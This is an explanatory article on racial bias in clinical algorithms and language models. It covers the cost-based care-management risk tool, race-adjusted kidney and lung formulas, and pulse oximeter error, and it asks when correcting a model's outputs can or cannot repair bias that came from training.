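# Racial bias in clinical AI recommendations, and when correcting outputs cannot repair bias from training

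## How a clinical algorithm reaches a recommendation, and what counts as racial bias

A clinical algorithm is a procedure that turns information about a patient into a prediction or a recommendation about care. The simplest are formulas doctors could calculate by hand, such as an estimate of kidney function from a blood test. Health systems also use statistical models that rank thousands of patients by risk, and clinicians can now ask questions of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which answer in prose. Researchers have found racial bias in all of these, meaning that Black patients can get worse or different recommendations than White patients with the same needs. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) argues that American health systems are adopting AI faster than they build the governance to detect such inequity. Runquist notes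 that the evidence is most extensive for bias against Black patients.

Once someone has found a bias of this kind, the easiest remedy is often to adjust the model's outputs without changing the model, by moving a cut-off, adding an instruction or asking a clinician to check. Whether that can work depends on where the bias came from, and finding the source requires understanding how the algorithm gets from a patient's chart to a recommendation.

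### From chart to recommendation

A health system might run a care-management program that offers extra nurse time and appointment slots to people with complex needs, such as a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure. Places are scarce, so the system uses a risk tool to help decide who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusual access to the inputs and outputs of one such tool, whose design is typical. The tool uses data from the patient's insurance claims for the previous year: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It does not use race.

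The developers had already fitted the model to past patients whose later outcomes they knew. The label, which is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict, was total medical spending in the following year. Spending is a proxy label because it stands in for illness, which no claims database records directly. The fitted model uses the new patient's claims to produce a score, which the health system compares with two thresholds. The health system automatically lists patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment. For other patients above the 55th, a primary care doctor receives background information and considers whether the program would help.

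A language model reaches its recommendation differently. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. As *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains, this stage takes no account of whether people judge an answer to be good, so developers then collect human feedback. Labelers rank candidate answers or mark where an answer breaks a written rule, and further training pushes the model toward the answers they preferred. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is an early account of this fine-tuning. A clinician then enters a prompt, such as a note about a patient with back pain and a request for a treatment plan, and the model returns an answer without anyone seeing a score or setting a threshold. The note may state the patient's race or imply it through a name or some other detail.

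### Where disadvantage enters and where people correct it

The first thing to check for bias is the label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* defines label bias as using a biased proxy instead of the ideal outcome, and gives health costs as its example. If Black patients receive less care for the same illness, spending on their care understates their need, and a model that predicts spending accurately will rank their need too low.

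The inputs can also be wrong. *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* points out that developers often train models on readings from biased devices, and that the models reproduce the error. According to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, having too few patients with darker skin in the data can worsen the measurement error of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen. Small samples do harm even when the devices are accurate, because a model fitted to few Black patients has less information to use when it scores the next one. The patients in the training data may also differ from those at the hospital using the model. *Bias in medical AI* recounts that the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool for a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of sepsis cases after deployment. That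 failure concerned patients in general, and it would amount to racial bias only if the model lost more accuracy for one racial group than for others.

For language models, the training text serves as the sample. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, a technique that finds recurring patterns of activity inside a model, to clinical discharge summaries. In Google's Gemma 2 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the pattern that activates on mentions of Black identity also activates on stigmatizing associations. This shows that the models learned a link between the two, but it does not by itself show that the link changed any recommendation.

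Some formulas include race as an explicit input. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) describes how older kidney equations adjusted the result for Black patients, based on observational studies that had not accounted for factors such as diet.

Developers can try to reduce bias at several stages, from the design of the model to its final output. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022, before language models became dominant in the field. Twenty-one of the studies changed the design of the model, for instance by choosing a different outcome or by adding or dropping race as an input. Ten changed the data before training, nine changed the training procedure, and eight corrected the finished model or its output.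 Some studies used more than one approach. The review classifies 85% of the results as effective, but none of the studies tested its correction in a real clinical setting, so "effective" means a better score on a fairness measure using past records.

Caton and Haas (2020) observe in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that correcting outputs requires only the predictions and each person's group, not access to the model. This makes it practical for a hospital that bought its tool from a vendor and may have nothing else to work with.

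Training-level bias is a racial disadvantage that comes from the labels, measurements, sample or text used to train a model. An output-level constraint is a rule applied after training to a model's outputs, or to how people use its score, without changing the model itself. Post-processing is the numerical kind of output-level constraint, which recalculates scores or moves thresholds, often by group.

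Output-level constraints include prompt instructions, such as "Do not make hidden assumptions about the patient based on their race", which the sparse-autoencoder study tried. They also include review by a clinician, though the reviewer can introduce bias too. Fine-tuning on human preferences is not an output-level constraint because it changes the model, even though its purpose is to change answers. Neither is replacing spending with a measure of illness, which means training a new model.

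*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes the strictest form of post-processing. The corrected decision may depend only on the score and the patient's group, with some randomness if needed. The correction therefore cannot distinguish between two Black patients with the same score, however different their illnesses.

### Two things called bias

Writers on this subject use "bias" for two quantities that respond differently to correction. The need gap is the difference in real health need between Black and White patients who receive the same score or recommendation. With H for need, S for the score and E for the average, the gap at a score s is

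E(H | S = s, Black) − E(H | S = s, White),

where the vertical bar means "given". For example:

At a score of 80, Black patients have an average of 5 chronic illnesses and white patients have 4, so the need gap is 1 illness.

The paired difference is the change in a recommendation when only the patient's stated or implied race changes. An investigator writes a case, presents it once with a Black patient and once with a White one, and compares the answers:

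A model recommends strong pain relief in 62 of 100 cases when the patient is White and in 55 of the same cases when the patient is Black, a paired difference of 7 percentage points.

The average difference can hide changes in opposite directions. If 11 of 100 patients lost the recommendation when their stated race was changed to Black and 4 gained it, the recommendation rate would fall by only 7 percentage points, but the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes, would be 15%. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses this kind of design to audit GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen.

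Neither the paired difference nor the need gap can substitute for the other. The care-management tool never received the patient's race, so changing the race on a patient's file could not change the score. Its paired difference was therefore zero, but its need gap could still be large. Deleting race from a prompt likewise removes any effect of the word itself but does not correct a misleading label. Reducing one quantity can even increase the other. If a hospital narrows a need gap by giving Black patients a lower threshold, it deliberately creates a paired difference, because two patients with otherwise identical charts may now get different recommendations based on race.

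A small paired difference also does not rule out racial bias. *Artificial Intolerance (2026)* reports that current frontier models appear fair when testers change only the stated demographics, but that stigmatizing language in the chart still skews their decisions. If clinicians use such language more often about Black patients, the wording of the notes will put those patients at a disadvantage, and a test that changes only the stated race will miss it.

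### Calibration and error rates

Audits of risk tools mostly rely on a handful of formulas. Let Y = 1 for a patient whose recorded outcome is illness and Y = 0 for a patient without it, and let the tool flag everyone whose score S exceeds a threshold t. Calibration is agreement between score and realized outcome. Calibration across race requires that the same score go with the same rate of illness in both groups:

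P(Y = 1 | S = s, Black) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, White), for every score s.

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags:

Sensitivity = P(S > t | Y = 1)
False positive rate = P(S > t | Y = 0)

Equalized odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, holds when both rates are equal across groups:

P(S > t | Y = y, Black) = P(S > t | Y = y, White), for y = 0 and y = 1.

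A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires only equal sensitivity across racial groups. It suits programs that offer help, where the patients harmed most are the ill ones the tool misses.

When illness is more common in one group, a tool generally cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, ill people have the same average score in both groups, and healthy people have the same average score in both groups. They proved that a score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of illness. The result applies to every method of scoring, including human judgment.

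Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a companion result for yes-or-no flags while studying COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. With p for the rate of the outcome in a group and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who have it,

False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

Equal PPV at one threshold is similar to calibration but not identical. Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another are ill, and in both groups the tool catches 60% of the ill and half of the people it flags are ill. The false positive rates must then be 15% and 6.7%, and a developer can make them equal only by letting the PPV or the share of ill people caught differ between the groups. A difference in error rates therefore does not by itself prove that the labels or data are faulty.

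All of these formulas also rely on the recorded outcome without testing whether it measures need. A score can be calibrated across race for spending and badly miscalibrated for health, which is why Obermeyer and colleagues checked the tool they studied against both. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that a test using only the prediction, the outcome and the group cannot distinguish between different causes that produce the same numbers. To find a gap in need between groups, an auditor needs a measure of need that is separate from the label.

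### Race as a recorded category

Comparing groups also requires data on each patient's race. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the categories for federal data, and its *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) calls them socio-political constructs, not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically. The revised standard has seven minimum categories. Adoption is slow, and agencies have until March 2027 just to submit their plans (OMB, 2026). According to Lowry's *New Report Calls for Changes to How Biomedical Research Uses Race* (2024), the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine also hold that race has no genetic or biological basis. They say that using race can be appropriate for identifying health disparities, and that removing it from clinical tools would not by itself resolve the problems.

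Ideally, patients report their own race. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) describes how, in practice, clerks have often judged it from a surname or appearance, and many records omit it. One New York City health system had no race or ethnicity on file for 57.9% of its 2.5 million patients.

Estimates of how accurately health records identify Black patients vary, partly because researchers treat missing entries differently. *Concordance Between Survey and Electronic Health Record Data* (Crull, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 34,017 adults with their survey answers and found that the records identified 97.2% of those who called themselves Black. That figure excludes people with missing data, and race was missing or refused in 7.8% of the records. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric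 Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) counted missing entries as errors. In the three Michigan systems it studied, the records matched the race parents reported for between 71% and 91% of Black children.

The Michigan records more often failed to list Black children as Black than wrongly listed other children as Black. Parents confirmed the race of at least 97% of the children recorded as Black, but in the system whose records matched parents' reports least often, 77 of 265 Black children were not recorded as Black. The records listed 38 of these children as "other" and 16 as White, and gave no race for 22. If that hospital gave Black patients their own threshold, the correction would not apply to these children until someone fixed their records.

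### The claim to be tested

A correction can make two groups equal by serving the better-served group worse without helping the other. This is called leveling down, and it does not count as a repair. The residual gap is the disadvantage that remains after the best possible correction to a model's outputs. The claim to be tested is that whenever a racial disadvantage comes from the labels, measurements, sample or text a model learned from, a residual gap will persist until someone changes the labels, the data or the model.

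## Predicting cost instead of illness: the care-management algorithm

Obermeyer and colleagues traced the care-management tool's bias to its source by linking its inputs and scores to patients' medical records. They studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital who were enrolled in risk-based contracts from 2013 to 2015. Under these contracts, the hospital shares the financial risk of its patients' care. The study compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White and gave no other race or ethnicity. All had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

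### Sicker at the same score

To look for a need gap, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, in the year the score covered. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol, than white patients. Their systolic blood pressure, the upper number in a reading, was 5.7 mmHg higher. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers estimated that these two differences imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. They extrapolated those percentages from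 earlier trials and long-term studies of other patients, not from deaths at this hospital.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how the gap affected who got places in the program. They started with everyone who scored above a chosen threshold, then replaced a White patient with a sicker Black patient who scored below it. They repeated the swap until the next White patient to leave and the next Black patient to enter were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The Black share also rose at every other threshold above the median.

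The 46.5% figure shows how far the tool departed from ranking people by illness, but a better tool would probably not reach it. The swaps use illness counts from the year the score predicts, and hospitals don't have those counts when they choose patients. The swaps also never give a Black patient's place to a sicker White patient.

### Why accurate cost predictions understate need

The tool predicted spending with almost no racial bias. At the median score, Black patients later averaged $5,147 in costs and White patients averaged $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

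The bias arose because care for Black patients cost less, by an average of $1,801 per year, than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Holding the specific illnesses constant reduced the difference to $1,144, so more than a third of the original gap reflected which conditions patients had. A simple comparison of spending would have missed the problem, because care for Black patients in the sample cost 12% more overall, but they also had 58% more active conditions.

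Lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending, since everyone in the sample had coverage. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, such as poor transportation and conflicts with work or child care, and to discrimination and mistrust within the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. Black patients in the study had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which fits a pattern of late or limited access to care. The study does not measure how much each cause contributed.

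A short derivation shows why these facts together produce a need gap. Let C be next year's cost, H the number of illnesses and S the score. Suppose that each additional illness adds b dollars to average cost, and that Black patients cost d dollars less than White patients with the same illnesses and the same score:

E(C | H = h, S = s, White) = a + b·h
E(C | H = h, S = s, Black) = a + b·h − d

Averaging over all patients with score s gives

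E(C | S = s, White) = a + b·E(H | S = s, White)
E(C | S = s, Black) = a + b·E(H | S = s, Black) − d

If the score is calibrated across race for cost, the two left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

E(H | S = s, Black) − E(H | S = s, White) = d/b

The left-hand side is the need gap. For example:

If care for Black patients costs $1,800 less than care for equally sick white patients, and each additional illness adds $3,600, Black patients will have on average half an illness more than white patients with the same score.

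Real costs do not rise linearly with illness, so the formula cannot reproduce the gap of one condition at the 97th percentile. The direction of the gap does not depend on linearity, however, because if Black patients cost less at every level of illness, they can match White patients' average cost only by being sicker.

The ratio d/b does not depend on the algorithm's accuracy, so a score calibrated for cost would have the same need gap even if a developer trained it on millions more patients or used a more powerful method. In this simplified model, a hospital could close the average gap without retraining by adding d dollars to every Black patient's predicted cost. But it would need data on illness to estimate d, and the tool would still rank Black patients against one another by expected spending.

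### How other inputs carry the spending gap

Although the tool did not use race, its scores matched the costs of both groups. If it had used only diagnoses, it would have predicted the same cost for Black and White patients with the same diagnoses, and Black patients would probably have cost less than predicted. They did not, so other inputs probably reflected the difference in cost. Past spending is an obvious candidate, because a patient who had trouble getting care last year may have the same trouble next year.

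This suggests that a model trained on a proxy label might do better with less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when that happens. Let X be the inputs that a developer plans to keep and Z an extra input. Write Ĉ(X) for the best prediction of cost from X alone, and Ĉ(X,Z) for the best prediction from both. If H is need, expressed on the same scale as cost, the change in error from adding Z is

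E[(Ĉ(X,Z) − H)²] − E[(Ĉ(X) − H)²] = {E[Var(C | X)] − E[Var(C | X,Z)]} − 2·E[Cov(Ĉ(X,Z), H | X)]

The term in braces is the improvement in predicting cost, which is never negative. The last term depends on whether, among patients with the same X, those with higher predicted costs also have greater need. If this covariance is zero or negative and the extra input changes the predictions at all, the larger model predicts cost better and need worse. For example:

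Two patients have the same diagnoses and are equally ill. One spent $9,000 on care last year, and the other spent $4,000 because she could not get time off work for appointments. A model that uses past spending will probably give the first patient a higher score, for a reason unrelated to illness.

The rule is simpler when a model uses a single extra input linearly. The developer should leave the input out if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it correlates positively with the label and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. The researchers' main example is policing. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again because of the heavier policing, but may be less likely to commit another crime, because it takes fewer offenses to build up the same record there.

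Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then tested the idea on synthetic data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real hospital data to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They then compared how many patients each model would enroll who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model would enroll more of these patients at every program size, and it would also enroll more Black patients.

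The comparison does not isolate the effect of past spending, because the smaller model also lost the demographic variables, which in the released data are age, sex and race. A cost model that receives race can learn directly that Black patients cost less, which the commercial tool could not do. Still, the experiment shows that a developer who has only a cost label can reduce the harm by choosing inputs carefully, although this requires training a new model.

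More information usually helps when the label differs from the truth only by random error. To tell whether adding an input will help, a developer has to know how it relates to true need, which usually hasn't been measured. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring need directly in a smaller group, even one too small to train a model on. Isley, Gaebler and Goel, in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, note that the theorem offers no practical way to select inputs, and propose using only criteria that experts have defined in advance.

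Isley and colleagues also measured how much bias a model can reproduce when it isn't given gender as an input. They altered evaluators' scores for 1,112 applications to a master's program to favor men by a known amount, then trained models to predict the altered scores from numerical summaries of the application text. The models reproduced about 91% of the added gap, because the text still revealed gender almost perfectly. That percentage does not carry over to the care-management tool, since insurance claims may reveal race less clearly than application essays reveal gender, but the mechanism could be the same.

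### Changing only the label

To test whether the label was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the hospital's data. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. None of the models used race. The table shows which of the remaining patients scored in the top 3%, and how much of the hospital's spending and illness they accounted for.

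| Label | Black share of top group | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top-scoring group. The group's share of total costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%, while its share of avoidable costs hardly changed. The method and patients were the same each time, which is strong evidence that the choice of label caused the difference. The group chosen by the chronic-condition model also had more illness, so the model was not simply replacing sicker White patients with healthier Black ones. A higher Black share alone does not prove that the gap in need shrank.

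Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since care-management programs exist partly to save money, and that it was standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. However, research suggests that these programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A health system that wants to save money this way should look for patients with high avoidable costs. The avoidable-cost model was best at identifying them, and its top group was 21.0% Black.

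After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the tool's manufacturer, which they did not name in the paper. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the results. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), lists the case under Optum, a large health-services company.

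The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The other 16% may remain partly because the new index still included cost, though the paper does not break it down.

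This repair changed the model itself but required neither new patients nor a new statistical method. The company already had the health data but had used a different column as the label.

### What doctors changed

The doctors who reviewed patients above the 55th percentile could notice those whom the score had ranked too low. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen by simulated rules. Two of the rules enrolled the same share of patients from each percentile of the original score as the hospital had, but chose differently within each percentile.

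| How patients were chosen | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random within each score percentile | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health within each score percentile | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

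Random selection within each percentile ignores race and everything else about the patient except the score. The Black share of patients actually enrolled was only 0.9 percentage points higher than under random selection. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their test gave a p-value of 0.83, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The enrolled patients also accounted for no more chronic illness than the randomly selected ones.

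In this hospital, giving doctors more information and asking them to consider each patient did not undo the bias in the score. This is weak evidence about doctors' judgment in general, because enrollment also depended on where patients received care, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance coverage was continuous. Doctors may also have had good reasons that are not in the data, such as knowing that a patient did not want the program.

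Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile (third row of the table) raised the Black share to 26.9%, close to the 29.2% reached by ranking everyone on predicted health. It also nearly doubled the share of chronic illness in the program compared with random selection. Post-processing the scores with a lower threshold for Black patients could raise their share just as much, but it could not identify the sicker ones among patients with the same score. To find them, the researchers had to train a second model on a measure of illness. A hospital could do the same without changing its vendor's tool if it had the data.

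### How far the findings reach

The detailed results come from a single academic hospital. The manufacturer's national analysis makes it unlikely that the need gap was unique to that hospital, but that analysis did not cover how doctors used the scores. Neither dataset included uninsured people, who may face greater barriers to care, so the spending gap could be larger where many patients lack coverage.

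The study also does not measure harm to patients. Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee that the gap between what such tools should predict and what they did predict "caused untold harm". The 2019 data show who received a high score and who enrolled, and it is reasonable to think that people who missed out on extra help did worse. To measure how much worse, researchers would have to follow similar patients with and without the program. The tool's design rests on a similar assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

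Obermeyer and colleagues hoped the manufacturer's example would lead others to fix their tools. Tradeoffs (2025), a health-policy news program, later reported on research by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and found that many hospitals were using AI but few were testing it for bias. In *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a KFF podcast episode published in June, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since 2019.

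The measure of illness counts a chronic condition only after someone has diagnosed it, so it can miss illness in people who see doctors less often. Black patients in the sample averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and White patients averaged 4.94, even though the Black patients were sicker. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap in need at the 97th percentile was larger than one condition. The blood tests offer a partial check because they do not depend on a diagnosis, but results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

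The repair has the same weakness because it relies on recorded conditions. If medical records miss m more illnesses in Black patients than in White patients with the same score, a new score that is perfectly calibrated across race for recorded conditions will still leave a need gap of m illnesses. The cost score left a gap of d/b for the same reason. The 84% reduction is also measured in recorded conditions, so it does not count illnesses that doctors had failed to diagnose.

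## Race-adjusted formulas, faulty sensors and missed diagnoses

Spending is one of several kinds of data that can misstate a patient's need. A formula can change an accurate blood test result because of the patient's race, a sensor can measure the blood incorrectly, and a medical record can leave out an illness that nobody tested for. Correcting these errors afterward depends on whether the output still contains enough information to recover the right value.

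A distortion is reversible if each output could have come from only one true value and someone knows the rule connecting the two. It is irreversible if patients with different true values end up with the same output. For example:

A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to everyone's weight is easy to correct by subtracting two. But if a scale shows "over 100" for everyone above 100 kilograms, nobody can work out a person's weight from the display, because 101 and 150 kilograms give the same reading.

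### The kidney multiplier

Doctors judge how well the kidneys filter blood by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), measured in milliliters per minute for a standard body size. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. For years many of them used the MDRD equation, named after the study that produced it (Modification of Diet in Renal Disease):

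eGFR = 175 × creatinine^(−1.154) × age^(−0.203) × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black)

The last factor raises a Black patient's estimate by 21.2%, which makes the kidneys look healthier. This matters for transplants, because American patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a donor kidney only when their eGFR is 20 or lower. For example:

Suppose a laboratory reports an eGFR of 24 for a Black patient, using the MDRD equation, which multiplies the result by 1.212 for Black patients. Without that multiplier, the eGFR would be 19.8, which is below the US limit of 20 for accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant. A White patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine would already qualify.

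Anyone who knows which equation the laboratory used, and whether it applied the multiplier, can make this correction from the reported number alone. Dividing by the multiplier is an output-level constraint that restores the unadjusted estimate exactly, because multiplying by a constant preserves every distinction between patients.

The correction fails if the laboratory has discarded the exact estimate. Many laboratories printed every MDRD result above 60 as ">60". A Black patient with an adjusted estimate of 65 had an unadjusted estimate of 53.6, low enough to suggest chronic kidney disease if it persisted, but the printed result was the same as a healthy person's. To find such patients, the laboratory would have to recalculate their estimates from the creatinine values.

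Recalculating a result also does not restore the time a patient lost while doctors relied on the old one. With the multiplier, a Black patient's unadjusted eGFR had to fall to 16.5 before the reported figure reached 20. If kidney function declines by 2 units a year, that delays listing for a transplant by about 21 months. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues note that since 2014 waiting time has counted from listing or from the first regular dialysis, whichever came first, so the multiplier mainly harmed patients before they began dialysis. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

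The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for the US waiting list, had to restore lost waiting time separately. It barred race-adjusted eGFR in 2022, and from January 2023 it required transplant hospitals to identify Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier and have their waiting time backdated. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had gained an average of about two years, according to the Associated Press. Backdating was possible because old laboratory results were still on file. It came too late for anyone who had died waiting, and it could not help patients whose doctors had never referred them.

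### Removing the multiplier does not reveal true kidney function

Dividing by 1.212 gives a Black patient the same estimate as a White patient with the same blood test result, but that estimate may still be inaccurate. Researchers can check it by injecting a substance that the kidneys filter out and timing how fast it leaves the blood. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared several equations with such measurements.

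The equation in wide use at the time, a 2009 successor to MDRD with a smaller race multiplier of 1.159, overestimated kidney function in Black participants by a median of 3.7 units. Without the multiplier, the same equation underestimated it by 7.1 units. The researchers therefore refitted the equation without race, using data from all participants. It then underestimated function by 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else.

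Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free equation more accurate and narrowed the differences between the groups. Adjusting the old output could not have achieved this, because two patients with the same creatinine, age and sex get the same eGFR even if one has more muscle and healthier kidneys. A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the race-free equations in September 2021.

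Replacing race in a calculator can be better than deleting it, as another example shows. Doctors used this calculator to estimate the chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier cesarean. According to Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, women who identified as Black or Hispanic had half the odds of being recommended to try. Higher rates of chronic high blood pressure explained the difference in risk, so the 2021 revision uses that condition instead of race. It still gives a lower estimate to women with the condition, but no longer lowers the estimate for healthy Black women.

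### Lung-function standards

Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out, usually in the first second. Clinicians compare the result with the amount they expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older standards also used race and expected less air from Black patients, often by 10% to 15%. For example:

A Black man blows out 2.8 liters of air in the first second of a lung function test. The expected value under a race-neutral standard is 3.5 liters, so his result is 80% of expected. A standard that lowers the expected value by 15% puts his result at 94%, and a doctor may see no cause for concern.

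The machine measured 2.8 liters in both cases. Race affects the result only when someone compares the measurement with a standard, so a clinic that kept the volumes can recalculate old results without retesting anyone. The American Thoracic Society adopted a race-neutral approach in 2023.

Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated that the switch could change the diagnosis of impaired breathing for 12.5 million people in the United States. Cases of impairment without blocked airways would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans. These projections are based on survey and patient data and assume that doctors and agencies would apply the new standard without changing their cut-offs.

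### Disputes over removing race

Diao and colleagues also found that the old and new lung standards predicted symptoms, use of health care and death about equally well. Because overall accuracy gives little reason to prefer either standard, the choice depends on what happens to people near a cut-off. A Black worker with a lower lung score might qualify for disability payments but fail the medical test for a job that requires a respirator. A surgeon might hesitate to remove part of a cancerous lung from a patient whose result now looks worse.

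The kidney equations raise the same difficulty. *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) projected that dropping the multiplier from the 2009 equation would raise the share of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 14.9% to 18.4%. A lower eGFR brings earlier specialist care and earlier listing for a transplant, but it can also lead doctors to reduce or withhold drugs that the kidneys clear, or hospitals to turn down prospective kidney donors. Whether a patient benefits depends on which of these decisions they face and whether the new estimate is closer to their real kidney function.

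A narrower racial gap can also be misleading. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues report that after the 2014 change to waiting-time rules, the gap between Black and White patients' rates of joining the kidney transplant waiting list narrowed, but the rates fell for every racial group. If no Black patient joined the list sooner, the gap narrowed through leveling down.

The change is still incomplete in late 2026. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), published in November, reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have given up race-based tools. In October, McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reported that health systems had adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organizations called for the use of race-free eGFR in medication decisions. A hospital's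 laboratory can therefore use an up-to-date formula while staff still choose doses by an older method.

### Why pulse oximeters read too high in darker skin

Reversing a formula is easy because someone wrote it down. A faulty sensor has no such record of its errors. Pulse oximeters shine red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimate what share of the blood's hemoglobin carries oxygen. They compare how much each color fluctuates with the pulse, and turn the ratio R into a reading:

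Reading = C₁ − C₂ × R

Manufacturers find the constants C₁ and C₂ by testing volunteers and comparing R with oxygen levels measured in their arterial blood, so the device is a small model fitted to a sample of people. About 85% of people in a typical sample have light skin, according to *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026).

Benner and colleagues trace the error to the light source. The light-emitting diodes (LEDs) give off a band of wavelengths, and melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the shorter ones more. The red light that gets through is therefore shifted slightly toward longer wavelengths, where blood with and without oxygen looks more alike. This lowers R and raises the reading. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (2025) supports this account with an experiment on live pigs, in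 which pigment weakened the red-light signal's response to changes in oxygen.

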